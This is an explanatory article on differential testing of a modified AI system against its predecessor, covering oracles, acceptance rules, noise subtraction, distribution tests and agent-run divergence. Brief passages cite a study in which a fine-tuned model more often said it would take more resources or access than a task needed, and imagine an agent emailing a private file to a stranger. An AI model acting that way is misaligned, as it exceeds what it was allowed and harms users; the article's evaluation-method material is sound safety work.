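# Testing a modified AI system against its predecessor

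## Using the old version as the standard of correctness

Differential testing, also called back-to-back testing, checks software by running two programs on the same inputs and examining the inputs on which their outputs differ. For a modified AI system, the two programs are the system before the modification (the predecessor) and the modified system that engineers must decide whether to accept (the candidate). The modification may be a round of further training, an edit to the code around a model, or a change that the system made to itself. The method is practical because a full written account of what an AI system should do rarely exists, while the predecessor can usually still be run.

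Suppose there is an AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop and can operate other programs. To read a file, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of text containing a tool's name and arguments. A parser, a few hundred lines of ordinary code, finds the call in the model's reply, splits it into its parts and passes them on. The agent has permission to improve its own code, and it rewrites the parser to make it faster.

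The documentation describes tool calls in one sentence, as objects in JSON (a common text format for structured data) with a name and a list of arguments. But engineers have patched the old parser many times. It accepts a stray comma before a closing bracket, which is invalid JSON but which the model sometimes writes. If a reply holds two calls, it runs them in order. It also cuts off any file name at the first apostrophe, so a request to delete "Anna's notes" becomes a request to delete "Anna", and nobody has noticed. Nobody on the team could list everything the old parser does, let alone everything it should do, so they need some other basis for accepting or rejecting the rewrite.

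### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is a means of deciding whether an output is right. The oracle problem is that testers often have no oracle, or only one that is too slow to use. The new parser can process ten thousand logged replies in seconds, but a person would need weeks to judge the results, and for the stray comma would first have to decide what counts as right.

William McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, called evaluating a test's result the ugliest problem in testing. He made an exception for crashes, which are never the right answer, so testers can recognise them as failures without an oracle. That helps little with the parser, whose worst fault is deleting the wrong file without crashing.

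Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as fallible aids to a decision. It distinguishes a miss, where a tester passes a program that did something wrong, from a false alarm, where a tester fails a program that behaved properly. Both errors matter when the old version is the oracle. An acceptance rule raises a false alarm when it rejects a modification that changed nothing that matters, such as a new parser that returns the same arguments in a different order.

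### From a second program to the previous version

One way around the problem is to use a second program as a check. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) defines a pseudo-oracle as a separately written program that takes the same input as the program under test, so that a tester can compare the two outputs. It is called "pseudo" because the second program is no more authoritative than the first, so a difference between the outputs shows only that someone should investigate.

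In the 1980s some engineers of safety-critical systems already had such second programs, for another purpose. They had several teams write the same program independently, then ran the versions together and took a vote on their outputs, hoping that the other versions would outvote one team's mistake. Between 1985 and 1987 NASA paid for 20 versions of a program for an inertial measurement unit, an instrument that tracks a craft's motion. *Experiments in Fault Tolerant Software Reliability* (McAllister, Tai and Vouk, 1987) reports on testing these versions against one another. The tests compared outputs pair by pair, and any difference beyond a set tolerance was a reason to investigate. This considerably raised the chance of detecting failures, provided that the versions did not tend to fail on the same inputs. It missed a failure whenever all the versions returned the same wrong answer. The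 report uses the example of a program that can only answer 0 or 1, where all wrong answers are the same, to show that versions can agree without being correct.

Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, then extended the technique from separately written programs to successive versions of one program. They argued for this largely on cost. Writing a program twice to test it is expensive, but every modification produces two almost equivalent versions at no extra cost, and the tester only has to build a tool that runs both on the same inputs and compares the results. They put the break-even point at 2 to 10 comparison tests for the price of one conventional test. They advised against the method where failures are obvious, where a table of correct answers exists, or where only a few tests need to be rerun.

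The parser meets none of these conditions for staying away, and their formula shows why volume matters. If a random test exposes a fault with probability p, a tester who wants to expose it at least once with confidence α needs

T = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − p)

tests. Suppose that the model writes the stray comma in one reply out of 200 and the new parser rejects every such reply. Then p is 0.005, and 99% confidence takes 919 replies. No one wants to check 919 parsed tool calls by hand for a single fault. A comparator does it at once, and it needs no stored answers, because the old parser produces them on demand for whatever inputs the tester chooses to generate.

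In the same report, Vouk and McAllister wrote that during first development, other kinds of testing should always follow the comparison, because it misses identical wrong answers. They conceded that when testing a modification, this worry "diminishes in importance because the testing has different goals." The tester now wants to know whether the change broke anything. This concession matters more for AI systems than it did for numerical libraries. It is reasonable where somebody has already tested the old version by other means, but much less so where the predecessor never had a specification either, as with the parser and its apostrophes.

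McKeeman, who gave differential testing its usual name, worked on compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions) at Digital Equipment Corporation. His team generated C programs at seven levels of quality, from random characters to programs resembling real ones, and ran them through several compilers. When results differed, another program shortened the test case, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few, often after 10,000 or more compilations. The method exposed new bugs every day, most of them in the compilers used for comparison. It also produced differences that were not bugs, because the C standard leaves many choices to the compiler.

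McKeeman also described what happens when a company retires an old compiler. The new one has to duplicate the old one's behaviour so as not to upset existing customers, and the comparison flags every difference, "correct or not". The old compiler's behaviour is then the requirement itself rather than evidence of what is correct.

Michael Feathers reached a similar position from the maintenance of old code. Feathers (2002) proposed "test coverings", sets of tests that hold the behaviour of a code base fixed while a programmer works on it. He later wrote about characterization tests, and Garcia (2016), in *Quote characterization tests*, reproduces the simple recipe for them from Feathers's book. The programmer writes a test that is certain to fail, reads in the failure message what the code actually does, and changes the test to expect that. For the parser, an engineer would assert that a logged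 reply yields the word "banana", learn that it yields a deletion of "Anna", and record that deletion as the expected result.

The old version can serve as the standard because in nearly every old system "what the system does is more important than what it is supposed to do". Feathers points out in *Characterization Testing* that most kinds of testing assume somebody knows what the code should do, and sometimes nobody does. A characterization test instead records what the code does, which *Empirical Characterization Testing* (2025) says may be neither correct nor desirable. Such a test is essentially differential testing with the predecessor's outputs recorded in advance. Testers don't have to keep the old version running, but they can compare results only for inputs that somebody thought to record.

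*Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes how Google began comparing two versions on the same input because hand-written test cases no longer scaled to its tens of thousands of engineers and billions of lines of code.

### Three comparisons that look alike

The word "differential" covers two quite different comparisons, and people readily confuse both with a third, the check against a specification.

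A specification states what the program should do, so a tester who checks an output against it can find that both the old and new versions are wrong. Its weakness is that it may not cover every case. The parser's one-sentence specification makes the stray comma an error but doesn't cover two calls in one reply.

Instead of checking a program against a written statement of what it should do, testers can compare it with a second program written independently to do the same job. Muehlboeck and Henzinger, who compare programs as they run, describe the second program as an implicit specification. If only one answer can be right and the programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is also some evidence that both are right, to the extent that their authors make mistakes independently.

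The new parser may share most of its code with the old one, and a retrained model starts from its predecessor's parameters, so the old and new versions can be expected to agree, even on their mistakes. A predecessor is therefore not strictly a pseudo-oracle in Weyuker's sense, because it was not written independently. Comparing the two versions can still show what the modification did. If two otherwise identical systems that give repeatable answers receive the same input in the same conditions and respond differently, the modification caused the difference. An independently written parser could not show this, because it would also differ from the old one in many ways unrelated to the rewrite.

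So evidence from one kind of comparison does not carry over to another without argument. McAllister and colleagues measured the gains on 20 programs written by separate teams. When Vouk and McAllister applied the same mathematics to old and new versions of one program, they assumed that errors introduced by a change are random and independent of earlier ones. That assumption is plausible for new errors but does not apply to errors already in the old version.

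### Four acceptance rules

Someone must still decide which of the listed differences block the candidate, and there are at least four ways to do so. Let T be the set of test inputs, P(x) the predecessor's output on input x, and C(x) the candidate's.

(a) The outputs are identical, meaning C(x) = P(x) for every x in T. For example, the new parser extracts the same calls as the old one from all ten thousand logged replies, including the deletion of "Anna".

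(b) No old success is lost, meaning that for every x in T, if P(x) is right, then C(x) is right. For example, the new parser may fix the apostrophe fault, but it must still run two calls in order if a judge has ruled that this is right.

(c) On every measure m, the new version C must score no more than a margin δ below the old version P, so m(C) ≥ m(P) − δ. For example, if the old parser handles 98% of a sample correctly and the margin is half a percentage point, the team accepts a new parser that handles at least 97.5% correctly.

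(d) No unintended change means that C(x) = P(x) for every x in T outside a declared set D, and C(x) is as declared for every x in D. For example, the agent states before the test that file names with apostrophes will now be preserved in full, and any other difference blocks the rewrite.

Rule (a) is the strictest rule. It is also the easiest to apply, because it doesn't require judging whether an output is correct, but it treats fixes and new errors alike. It also assumes that the predecessor gives the same output for the same input every time, which is true of a parser but often not of a language model.

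Rule (b) allows repairs but brings back the oracle problem, because somebody must decide which of the old outputs were right. McKeeman argued that automatically checking that a result has not changed serves no purpose unless the result is known to be correct. Yet in the same article he recommended recording a compiler's unverified output as a provisional standard, on the grounds that a wrong record leaves the compiler no worse off and that any later difference proves one of the two versions wrong. The two remarks are consistent if the purpose of such a record is to alert the tester to changes, since the tester learns nothing about correctness while the output stays the same.

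Rule (b) places no limit on what the candidate does where the predecessor was already wrong. For example, the new parser might turn "Anna's notes" into an empty file name, and the deletion tool might respond to an empty name by clearing the whole directory. Rule (b) would allow this because no old success would be lost, but rule (a) would not.

Rule (c) compares totals, so it can miss losses that are offset by gains. If the predecessor gets 90 of 100 items right and the candidate gets 92, the candidate looks better, but it may have failed five items that the predecessor got right and passed seven that the predecessor got wrong. In that case, the team would reject it under rule (b). Measuring accuracy requires a way to judge correctness, unlike some other measures, such as speed.

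Rule (d) goes back to the 1990 report, in which Vouk and McAllister had the tester draw up a file of "expected differences" from the planned modification before any comparison began. A warning is then raised by any difference not listed in the file, and by any agreement where the file predicted a difference. Such an agreement may mean that the modification did not work, as when file names in the example still break off at the apostrophe. Vouk and McAllister also advised re-examining even the expected differences unless the file gives their size and direction, since an output that should change can still change in the wrong way. If the tester declares no expected differences, rule (d) is the same as rule (a). The declaration is easy to write for a parser and much harder for a retrained model.

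All four rules apply only to the inputs in T. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes that finding the behavioural difference between two programs is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can do it for every pair. A claim that the modified system behaves like its predecessor therefore covers only the inputs tested.

Testers call the approach conservative because it presumes that the old behaviour is the required behaviour and leaves it to the proponent of a change to show otherwise. The presumption is strongest in rule (a), and rule (d) lets a proponent rebut it in advance. It is somewhat justified, because the old version has been in use and other code and other people have adapted to it, sometimes to its faults. But the approach can still be unsafe, for example for a user with a folder called "Anna".

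Evidence about a rule needs to show both how many regressions it catches and which flaws it preserves. A regression is a case that the predecessor handled correctly and the candidate handles incorrectly. To count the regressions that a rule misses, the experimenter must know of them from another source, such as faults planted on purpose or test items with known answers. The preserved flaws include those that both versions share, which no comparison flags, and those that remain because a team discarded a repair that showed up as a difference. A rule that rejected every candidate would catch every regression but keep every flaw, so a high catch rate alone does not justify adopting a rule.

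## How to compare two AI systems that answer differently each time

A single mismatch between two versions of a language model proves very little, unlike a mismatch between the old parser and the new one, which shows that the rewrite changed something. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it usually draws each one at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model should always take the most likely token, yet its outputs still vary. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) attribute this to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests the server is handling. When they repeated a test of an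 unchanged model on 25,282 questions, 1.3% of the scores flipped between right and wrong.

Suppose the engineers now retrain the model that writes the agent's tool calls. To compare it with its predecessor, they freeze the predecessor, choose inputs and run both versions under the same conditions. They decide which pairs of outputs count as the same, subtract the disagreement that chance alone would produce, and sort the remaining differences. They can apply an acceptance rule only after completing these steps.

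### Freezing the predecessor and choosing inputs

Freezing a model means keeping everything that affects its answers the same, including its parameters, instructions, tools, sampling settings and the software that runs it. A single setting can change the result of a comparison. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained one copy of a small open model on correct medical advice and another on advice that was subtly harmful in three quarters of the cases. He then asked both whether they would take more resources or access than a task needed. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, he could not tell them apart. With reasoning switched off, the second copy gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. Engineers who tested only with reasoning on would have missed this difference, so the comparison has to cover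 every setting in which people will use the system.

Kaplan also found that the unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points from one server instance to another. Running both versions side by side on one machine is therefore safer than comparing the candidate's scores today with its predecessor's scores from last month.

A team that rents its model from a provider may be unable to freeze it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 rented models over more than four months. It also reports that two providers declined to give details when asked about suspected changes, and that one of them said it makes changes regularly. A team that can't freeze its model has to record the predecessor's outputs in advance, as in a characterization test.

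The inputs may be existing test questions, replayed conversations with real users, or prompts from an automated search for disagreement. To save effort when checking for a loss of accuracy, Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that the unmodified model always gets right or always gets wrong, because only questions whose score changes are informative. They ran an unmodified model ten times, with a little added randomness, on 12,032 exam-style questions, and 5,604 were always right or always wrong. Dropping these cut the test by about half and kept 2,116 of the 2,472 changes in one modified model. The other 356 changes were on questions where the predecessor had scored the same in all ten runs. These changes are the least likely to be due to chance, so a team looking for regressions has good reason to keep such questions.

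### When two outputs count as the same

If the old model writes "I've deleted the file" and the new one writes "The file is gone", someone has to decide whether the two answers count as different. There are five common tests for this, and each produces its own kinds of error.

| Test of sameness | Harmless differences it flags | Real changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Any rewording | None in the text itself |
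| Structured fields, such as a tool's name and arguments | Fields in another order, or two spellings of one argument | Anything outside the fields, such as telling the user that a backup exists when it doesn't |
| Final answer | Few | A different route to the same answer, or a worse kind of wrong answer |
| Embedding distance | A new style or length | One altered digit, or an added "not" |
| A model as judge | Cases where the judge wavers | Whatever the judge overlooks or has no instructions about |

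Comparing exact text does not work for long replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, point out that a small sample of long replies may contain no two that match exactly. The predecessor's own replies then differ from each other almost every time, so the candidate's replies cannot differ from them noticeably more often.

Structured fields suit the agent better, but the tester still has to choose how much of the record to compare. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) lists increasingly detailed options: the final decision, the set of tools called, their order, their arguments and the results they returned. Two runs may call the same tools in the same order but look up different customers, which only a comparison of arguments reveals. The tester can usually ignore a different order of fields within one call, but not a different account number.

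Checking only the final answer can hide differences in how two systems fail. Gao and colleagues compared two versions of a model that both did badly on programming tasks. One wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish, but a right-or-wrong check would have scored them alike.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester counts two replies as the same if their lists are close enough. This works well for reworded replies, but it may also count "delete the notes" and "do not delete the notes" as the same, because they share a subject and nearly all their words.

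Using a language model as the judge is the most flexible option. Kaplan had one classify the replies in his experiment, and when it classified 600 of them again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. However, it systematically misclassified replies based on a misunderstanding of the question, putting them under one of the available answers. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases mostly cancel out because they affect both versions, unless the difference between the versions falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. This exception is a problem for retrained models, which may have new kinds of fault that the judge's instructions don't cover.

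A team can mix the tests, for example by comparing the arguments of a deletion exactly and having a judge assess the accompanying message.

### Subtracting chance variation

Engineers at Twitter (now X) faced the same problem in ordinary web services, whose replies contain timestamps and random values. The company's *Diffy* (2015) describes a tool that sends every request to the candidate and to two identical copies of the old service. Any difference between the two old copies must be noise, so their rate of disagreement gives a noise floor, the amount of disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.

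Diffy compares rates over many requests because single requests can be misleading. Suppose a reply contains a random yes or no. The two copies of the old code agree half the time, and in half of those cases the new code differs from both, so a quarter of all requests look like errors in the new code. But over many requests, the old copies disagree with each other 50% of the time, and the new code disagrees with each of them 50% of the time. Diffy ignores a difference when the two rates are roughly the same.

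The retrained model can go through the same comparison. Say that the engineers run the predecessor twice and the candidate once on 2,000 prompts. The predecessor disagrees with itself on 8% of them (160 prompts) and with the candidate on 11% (220 prompts), so the excess is 3 percentage points. If the two rates are treated as independent, the standard error of the excess is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 2,000 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0093,

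and an approximate 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way, from 1.2 to 4.8 points. Zero lies outside the interval, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The two rates aren't independent, because they come from the same prompts and, in Diffy's arrangement, share one run of the predecessor. Prompts that the predecessor answers inconsistently tend to appear in both counts. If 120 prompts appeared in both, for instance, the interval for the excess would narrow to between 1.8 and 4.2 points, so the simple calculation would overstate the uncertainty.

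But the excess can be zero even when the candidate behaves very differently from the predecessor. Suppose that the predecessor, when told to tidy a folder, asks for confirmation half the time and deletes files straight away the other half, while the candidate always asks. Two runs of the predecessor disagree 50% of the time, and so do a run of the predecessor and a run of the candidate, so the excess is zero. It would also be zero if the candidate always deleted files straight away. If the predecessor asked 60% of the time and the candidate always asked, the excess would be negative, because 48% of pairs of predecessor runs would disagree but only 40% of pairs with one run from each system would.

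What gives the change away is that the candidate never disagrees with itself, and Diffy runs only one copy of the candidate. The remedy is to run the candidate twice as well. Write d(P,C) for the rate at which predecessor and candidate disagree, and d(P,P) and d(C,C) for the rates at which each disagrees with itself. Then compute

D = 2 × d(P,C) − d(P,P) − d(C,C).

In the example, D = 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. For a single prompt, D equals the sum of the squared differences between the two versions' probabilities of each answer, here (0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)² = 0.5. Apart from sampling error, D is zero only if each answer has the same probability under both versions. Estimating D requires a fourth run for every prompt.

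### Tests for scores and tests for whole distributions

D is a special case of the maximum mean discrepancy, which Gao and colleagues use. They add the average similarity between two outputs of the old system to the average similarity between two outputs of the new one, then subtract twice the average similarity between an old output and a new one. The result is D if similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

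To turn the measure into a statistical test, the tester pools the two systems' outputs for each prompt, then repeatedly relabels them "old" and "new" at random and recalculates the measure. If hardly any of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Statisticians call this a two-sample test because it checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers to the prompts.

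Gao and colleagues had most success measuring the similarity of two texts by counting the positions at which both have the same token. With 25 prompts and ten outputs per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it typically caught a real modification about three times in four. The modifications were watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced a different distribution of outputs than Meta's published parameters did.

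Later work has made such tests more efficient or more sensitive. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that ranks the new system's output among many outputs from the old one. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. This test detected light retraining better than the maximum mean discrepancy. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts both approaches with comparisons in which the two systems share a random seed, the number that fixes the random draws, which reduces random variation. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the exact-match version, in effect D, to an agent's choice of tools. Exact matching works there because an agent has only a handful of tools to choose from, whereas the number of possible paragraphs is practically unlimited.

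A test of equality is of little use for a retrained model, though, because retraining changes all of the model's behavior slightly, and with enough samples the test will nearly always detect a difference. Gao and colleagues trained a model briefly on programming examples and then tested it on an unrelated task, continuing Wikipedia paragraphs. Their test still detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the training data. The size of D and the prompts on which it is largest are more useful to an engineer than whether the test finds a difference.

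Where the right answers are known, a paired test can show whether the candidate is worse than its predecessor. Quinn McNemar noticed in 1947 that when two methods are tested on the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right help to tell them apart. Let b be the number of questions that only the predecessor got right, and c the number that only the candidate got right. If the versions are equally good, each of these b + c questions is like the toss of a fair coin, with heads meaning that only the predecessor got it right. Kübler and colleagues calculate the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses, and suspect a decline when that probability is small.

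The earlier candidate scored 92 out of 100 against the predecessor's 90, with five losses and seven gains. Twelve coin tosses would give five or more losses 81% of the time, so there is no sign of a decline. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example in which eight questions went one way and one went the other. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, only about 4% of the time.

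Comparing question by question makes the test sensitive. Kübler and colleagues found that one compressed model's accuracy had dropped by 0.79 points. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur only about once in 60,000 tests. In a larger model, they could detect a drop as small as 0.3 points. They also found that the number of changed scores is a poor guide to lost accuracy. In the model with the 0.79-point drop, 9.03% of scores changed, while in another compressed model 8.71% changed and accuracy did not fall.

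That second model passes a rule that limits the loss in total score. It does badly under a rule that no old success may be lost, because 8.71% of 25,282 questions is about 2,200 changes, and roughly half of them must have been losses. Some of the changes were due to chance, since changing only the hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8% of scores. McNemar's test cannot separate chance changes from real ones. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that the test treats each outcome as fixed and does not show how much a rerun would differ. Measuring that difference requires running the same question repeatedly.

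### From differences to a decision

Of the 220 prompts on which the retrained model disagreed with its predecessor, about 160 would probably have shown a disagreement even without the retraining. A single pair of outputs per prompt cannot show which ones. So before anyone reads the outputs, the engineers should run both versions another ten times on each of the 220 prompts and judge by the new runs alone. The first runs are biased because they were used to select the prompts. If the old model asked for confirmation all ten times and the new one never did, the difference is real, but if both asked about half the time, the original disagreement was noise. This takes 4,400 extra runs and spares people from reading most of the list. It will miss a prompt like the folder example if the first runs happened to agree, which is a reason to calculate D over the whole set as well.

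People or a judge then sort the lasting differences into changes the team declared in advance, repairs, regressions and changes that don't matter. The oracle problem applies again here, but to a few dozen prompts instead of 2,000.

The acceptance rules also need new wording. Instead of "identical outputs", they must require "the same distribution of outputs, to within a margin". They must also count a fall in the probability of success, rather than a single lost success, as a regression. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a regression this way, as a new success rate that is lower than the old one by more than a margin δ. It also adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. With an interval from 1.2 to 4.8 points for excess disagreement, the retrained model passes if the team tolerates 5 points and fails if it tolerates only 1. If the margin is 3 points, the result is inconclusive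 and the engineers need more runs.

Without that third verdict, teams easily mistake a failure to find a difference for evidence that there is none. Kaplan guards against this in two ways. He samples every model twice and checks that comparing a model with itself shows no difference. On one set of questions, the 95% interval included zero in 38 of 40 such comparisons. He also reports the smallest change that his test would detect 80% of the time. With 30 questions in six wordings each, this was about 3 points when the model's answers were steady and 6.5 to 11 points when they varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A team that tolerates a 2-point loss and runs a test of this size could pass a candidate that loses more than that, because the test was too small to detect it.

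### How many runs a rare fault needs

The formula that gave 919 replies for the stray comma works for rarer faults too. Suppose that the retrained model deletes the wrong folder once in 100,000 runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, the engineers need

T = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000

runs. Their 2,000 prompts give them a 2% chance. A handy approximation for 95% confidence is three divided by the fault's probability. It also works in reverse: 300,000 runs without a fault suggest that the true rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, for inputs like the ones tested.

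Seeing a rare fault once in the new model doesn't show that retraining caused it, because the predecessor may have had it too. If the old model deletes the wrong folder in one of every 100,000 runs and the new model does so in two, engineers need nearly two million runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They also need a way to recognise a wrong deletion in each run. Random sampling alone is therefore a poor way to catch rare, serious faults.

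Even a moderate number of runs is expensive when the system is an agent. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. A suite of 50 scenarios then needs 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 for a complex run, each comparison costs $25,000 to $75,000. The estimate of 100 runs fits a predecessor whose success rate is already known and close to 90%. If the engineers have to measure both versions' success rates and both are near 50%, the usual formula gives more than 400 runs of each version.

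Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks, going through the full set ten times for each setup. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a setup's best and worst passes, even though nothing had changed. They calculate that, with typical variation between passes, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes 9 full passes for each, and a 1-point difference takes 36. A single pass for each version, which they describe as standard practice, isn't enough to detect differences that small.

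### Why agents are harder to compare

Agents also raise a difficulty that more runs don't remove. A chatbot's answer to one test question has no effect on the next question, but an agent's first action determines what it sees next. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of one model on the same repair task at temperature zero. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its repair in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

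After such a split, step 5 of one run no longer corresponds to step 5 of the other. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a hotel and then a flight in one run, and does the reverse in another. A step-by-step comparison shows two contradictions, even though both runs end with the same bookings. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) compares the first five commands in each run, but warns that harmless differences in options or order count as divergence. Comparing the first source file that the agent opens in each run proved more meaningful.

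Taking a recording of the old agent and asking what the new one would have done at each step does not avoid the problem, because a different action early on can change everything that follows. To test how much this matters, Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, stopped coding agents partway through a task, rebuilt the situation in a fresh copy of the environment, and let a different model continue. As a baseline for random variation, she also let the same model continue from the same point. When the switch came early in the task, the new model's first action differed from the recording in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 35% when one of the two models she used continued its own run and 6% when the other did. Only 3% to 8% of the recorded steps after an early switch still described a situation that the new model would have reached.

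Her two models differed in size, a bigger change than most retraining, so a lightly retrained agent may well stay closer to its predecessor. The agents also solved at most 3% of their tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a switch changes the final result. But it does offer a sound way to compare single decisions. Engineers can rebuild one situation many times and let each version choose its next action from there. Both versions then face the same input, and the engineers can calculate D for their choices.

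Rebuilding the situation is not always possible. Gonuguntla repeated 11,702 recorded actions, and 99.99% of them ended with the same success or error code as the original. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses a stricter check that also compares what the commands print, and only 70 of 94 recorded runs passed. Most of the others failed because a command printed something different each time.

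The predecessor's recordings also contain only situations that the predecessor reached. A retrained agent that starts by moving every file to a new folder will face choices that no old recording contains. The engineers can cover some of these by also starting the old model from situations in the new one's recordings. They can also run both versions to the end many times and compare the final results, such as which files still exist. That comparison ignores harmless differences in the steps taken, but it also misses harm along the way, such as an agent emailing a private file to a stranger before leaving the folder in the correct state.

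## What agreement and disagreement with the predecessor can prove

Suppose an input has exactly one right answer, like a logged reply from which the parser should extract one particular deletion. Each version may be right or wrong, and if both are wrong, their answers may be the same or different. The table lists the five possible outcomes, with numbers from an invented example in which engineers run both versions on 10,000 such inputs. The predecessor gets 90% right and the candidate 92%.

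| Outcome | Predecessor | Candidate | Outputs | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Right | Right | Same | 8,700 |
| Regression | Right | Wrong | Different | 300 |
| Fix | Wrong | Right | Different | 500 |
| Inherited flaw | Wrong | Wrong | Same | 400 |
| Changed error | Wrong | Wrong | Different | 100 |

A right output and a wrong output can't be the same, so every regression on a tested input must appear as a difference between the two versions' outputs. An inherited flaw never appears this way, because both versions give the same wrong output. Both points are true however good or bad the versions are, and nobody has to know the right answers. They are also true for inputs with several right answers, but there a difference may only mean that the versions gave different right answers.

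In the example, the comparison flags 900 of the 10,000 inputs: 300 regressions, 500 fixes and 100 changed errors. Engineers have to judge three flagged inputs, on average, to find one regression, which is still far less work than judging all 10,000. The candidate is also wrong on 400 of the 9,100 inputs that nobody looks at, so the comparison exposes half of its 800 errors.

Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the candidate is right. Matching outputs are right 95.6% of the time (8,700 of 9,100), against 92% for the candidate overall. When the outputs differ, the candidate is wrong 44% of the time, so these inputs are worth checking, but the predecessor is wrong on 67% of them. A team that required identical outputs would lose 500 fixes to avoid 300 regressions.

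Using the predecessor's outputs as an answer key would also be a mistake. This method would count 400 inherited flaws as right and 500 fixes as wrong, giving the candidate a score of 91%. That is close to the true 92% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

The number of differences does limit how much worse the candidate can be on these inputs, even before anyone judges an output. Regressions and fixes together can't exceed the 900 differences, so the two versions' accuracy can't differ by more than 9 percentage points. If the team also knows both total scores, perhaps because a benchmark publishes totals without the individual answers, it knows that there are 200 more fixes than regressions, so there can be at most (900 − 200) / 2 = 350 regressions. If there are no differences, the candidate has no regressions on these inputs and exactly as many errors as its predecessor, but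 the comparison doesn't show how many that is.

### How a regression can still go unnoticed

Comparing a system with its predecessor won't reveal a regression if no test input triggers it. The new parser might fail only on replies with four levels of nested brackets, and the ten thousand logged replies might not include any. The comparison can also miss a regression if it counts outputs as matching too easily. For example, an embedding comparison might treat two sentences as equivalent even though one is missing a "not".

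With a language model, chance can hide a regression too. Suppose the old model handles a request correctly nine times out of ten and the retrained model only five. If engineers run each version once and record only whether it succeeded, the results will match half the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5).

Finally, the old answer may no longer be right. Suppose the company moves its customers' files to a new server, and both versions of the agent keep writing to the old address. Their outputs match, and users lose files. This is an inherited flaw, since the predecessor would also fail today, but to a user it looks like a task that used to work and no longer does. Teams that compare against recorded outputs are especially likely to miss this problem, because they never rerun the old version and see it fail.

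### Why two versions fail on the same inputs

Both versions are wrong on 500 of the 10,000 inputs. If their errors were independent, error rates of 10% and 8% would produce only about 80 such inputs. But we should expect a much larger overlap, even between programs written by people who have never met. The standard explanation is a model from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report on systems in which several versions of a program vote.

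The model starts from a large population of programmers who all write a program for the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of these programs that fail on it, which amounts to the input's difficulty. If someone picks two of the programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that users send gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

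where E stands for the average over inputs and Var for the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two programs' failure rates, which would be the whole answer if failures were independent. The variance comes on top. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

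They illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one always applies to both coins. Each coin then lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The difference comes from the shared condition, since neither coin affects the other.

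The effect is much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the other 8,000 cause no failures. An average program then fails on 1,000 inputs, and two separately written programs both fail on about 500, compared with 100 if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they assumed a distribution they considered reasonable. In it, 98.98% of inputs cause no program to fail, while the hardest inputs, one in 100,000, cause a tenth of the programs to fail. A single program fails with probability 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. By the formula above, two programs fail together with probability 6.0 × 10⁻⁶, about 145 times the 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ expected if they failed independently. To get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, a designer would need 17 versions, compared with 5 under independence.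 Because the distribution is assumed, these figures show only how large the effect of varying difficulty could be. Knight and Leveson's experiment, described in the next section, examined the effect in real programs.

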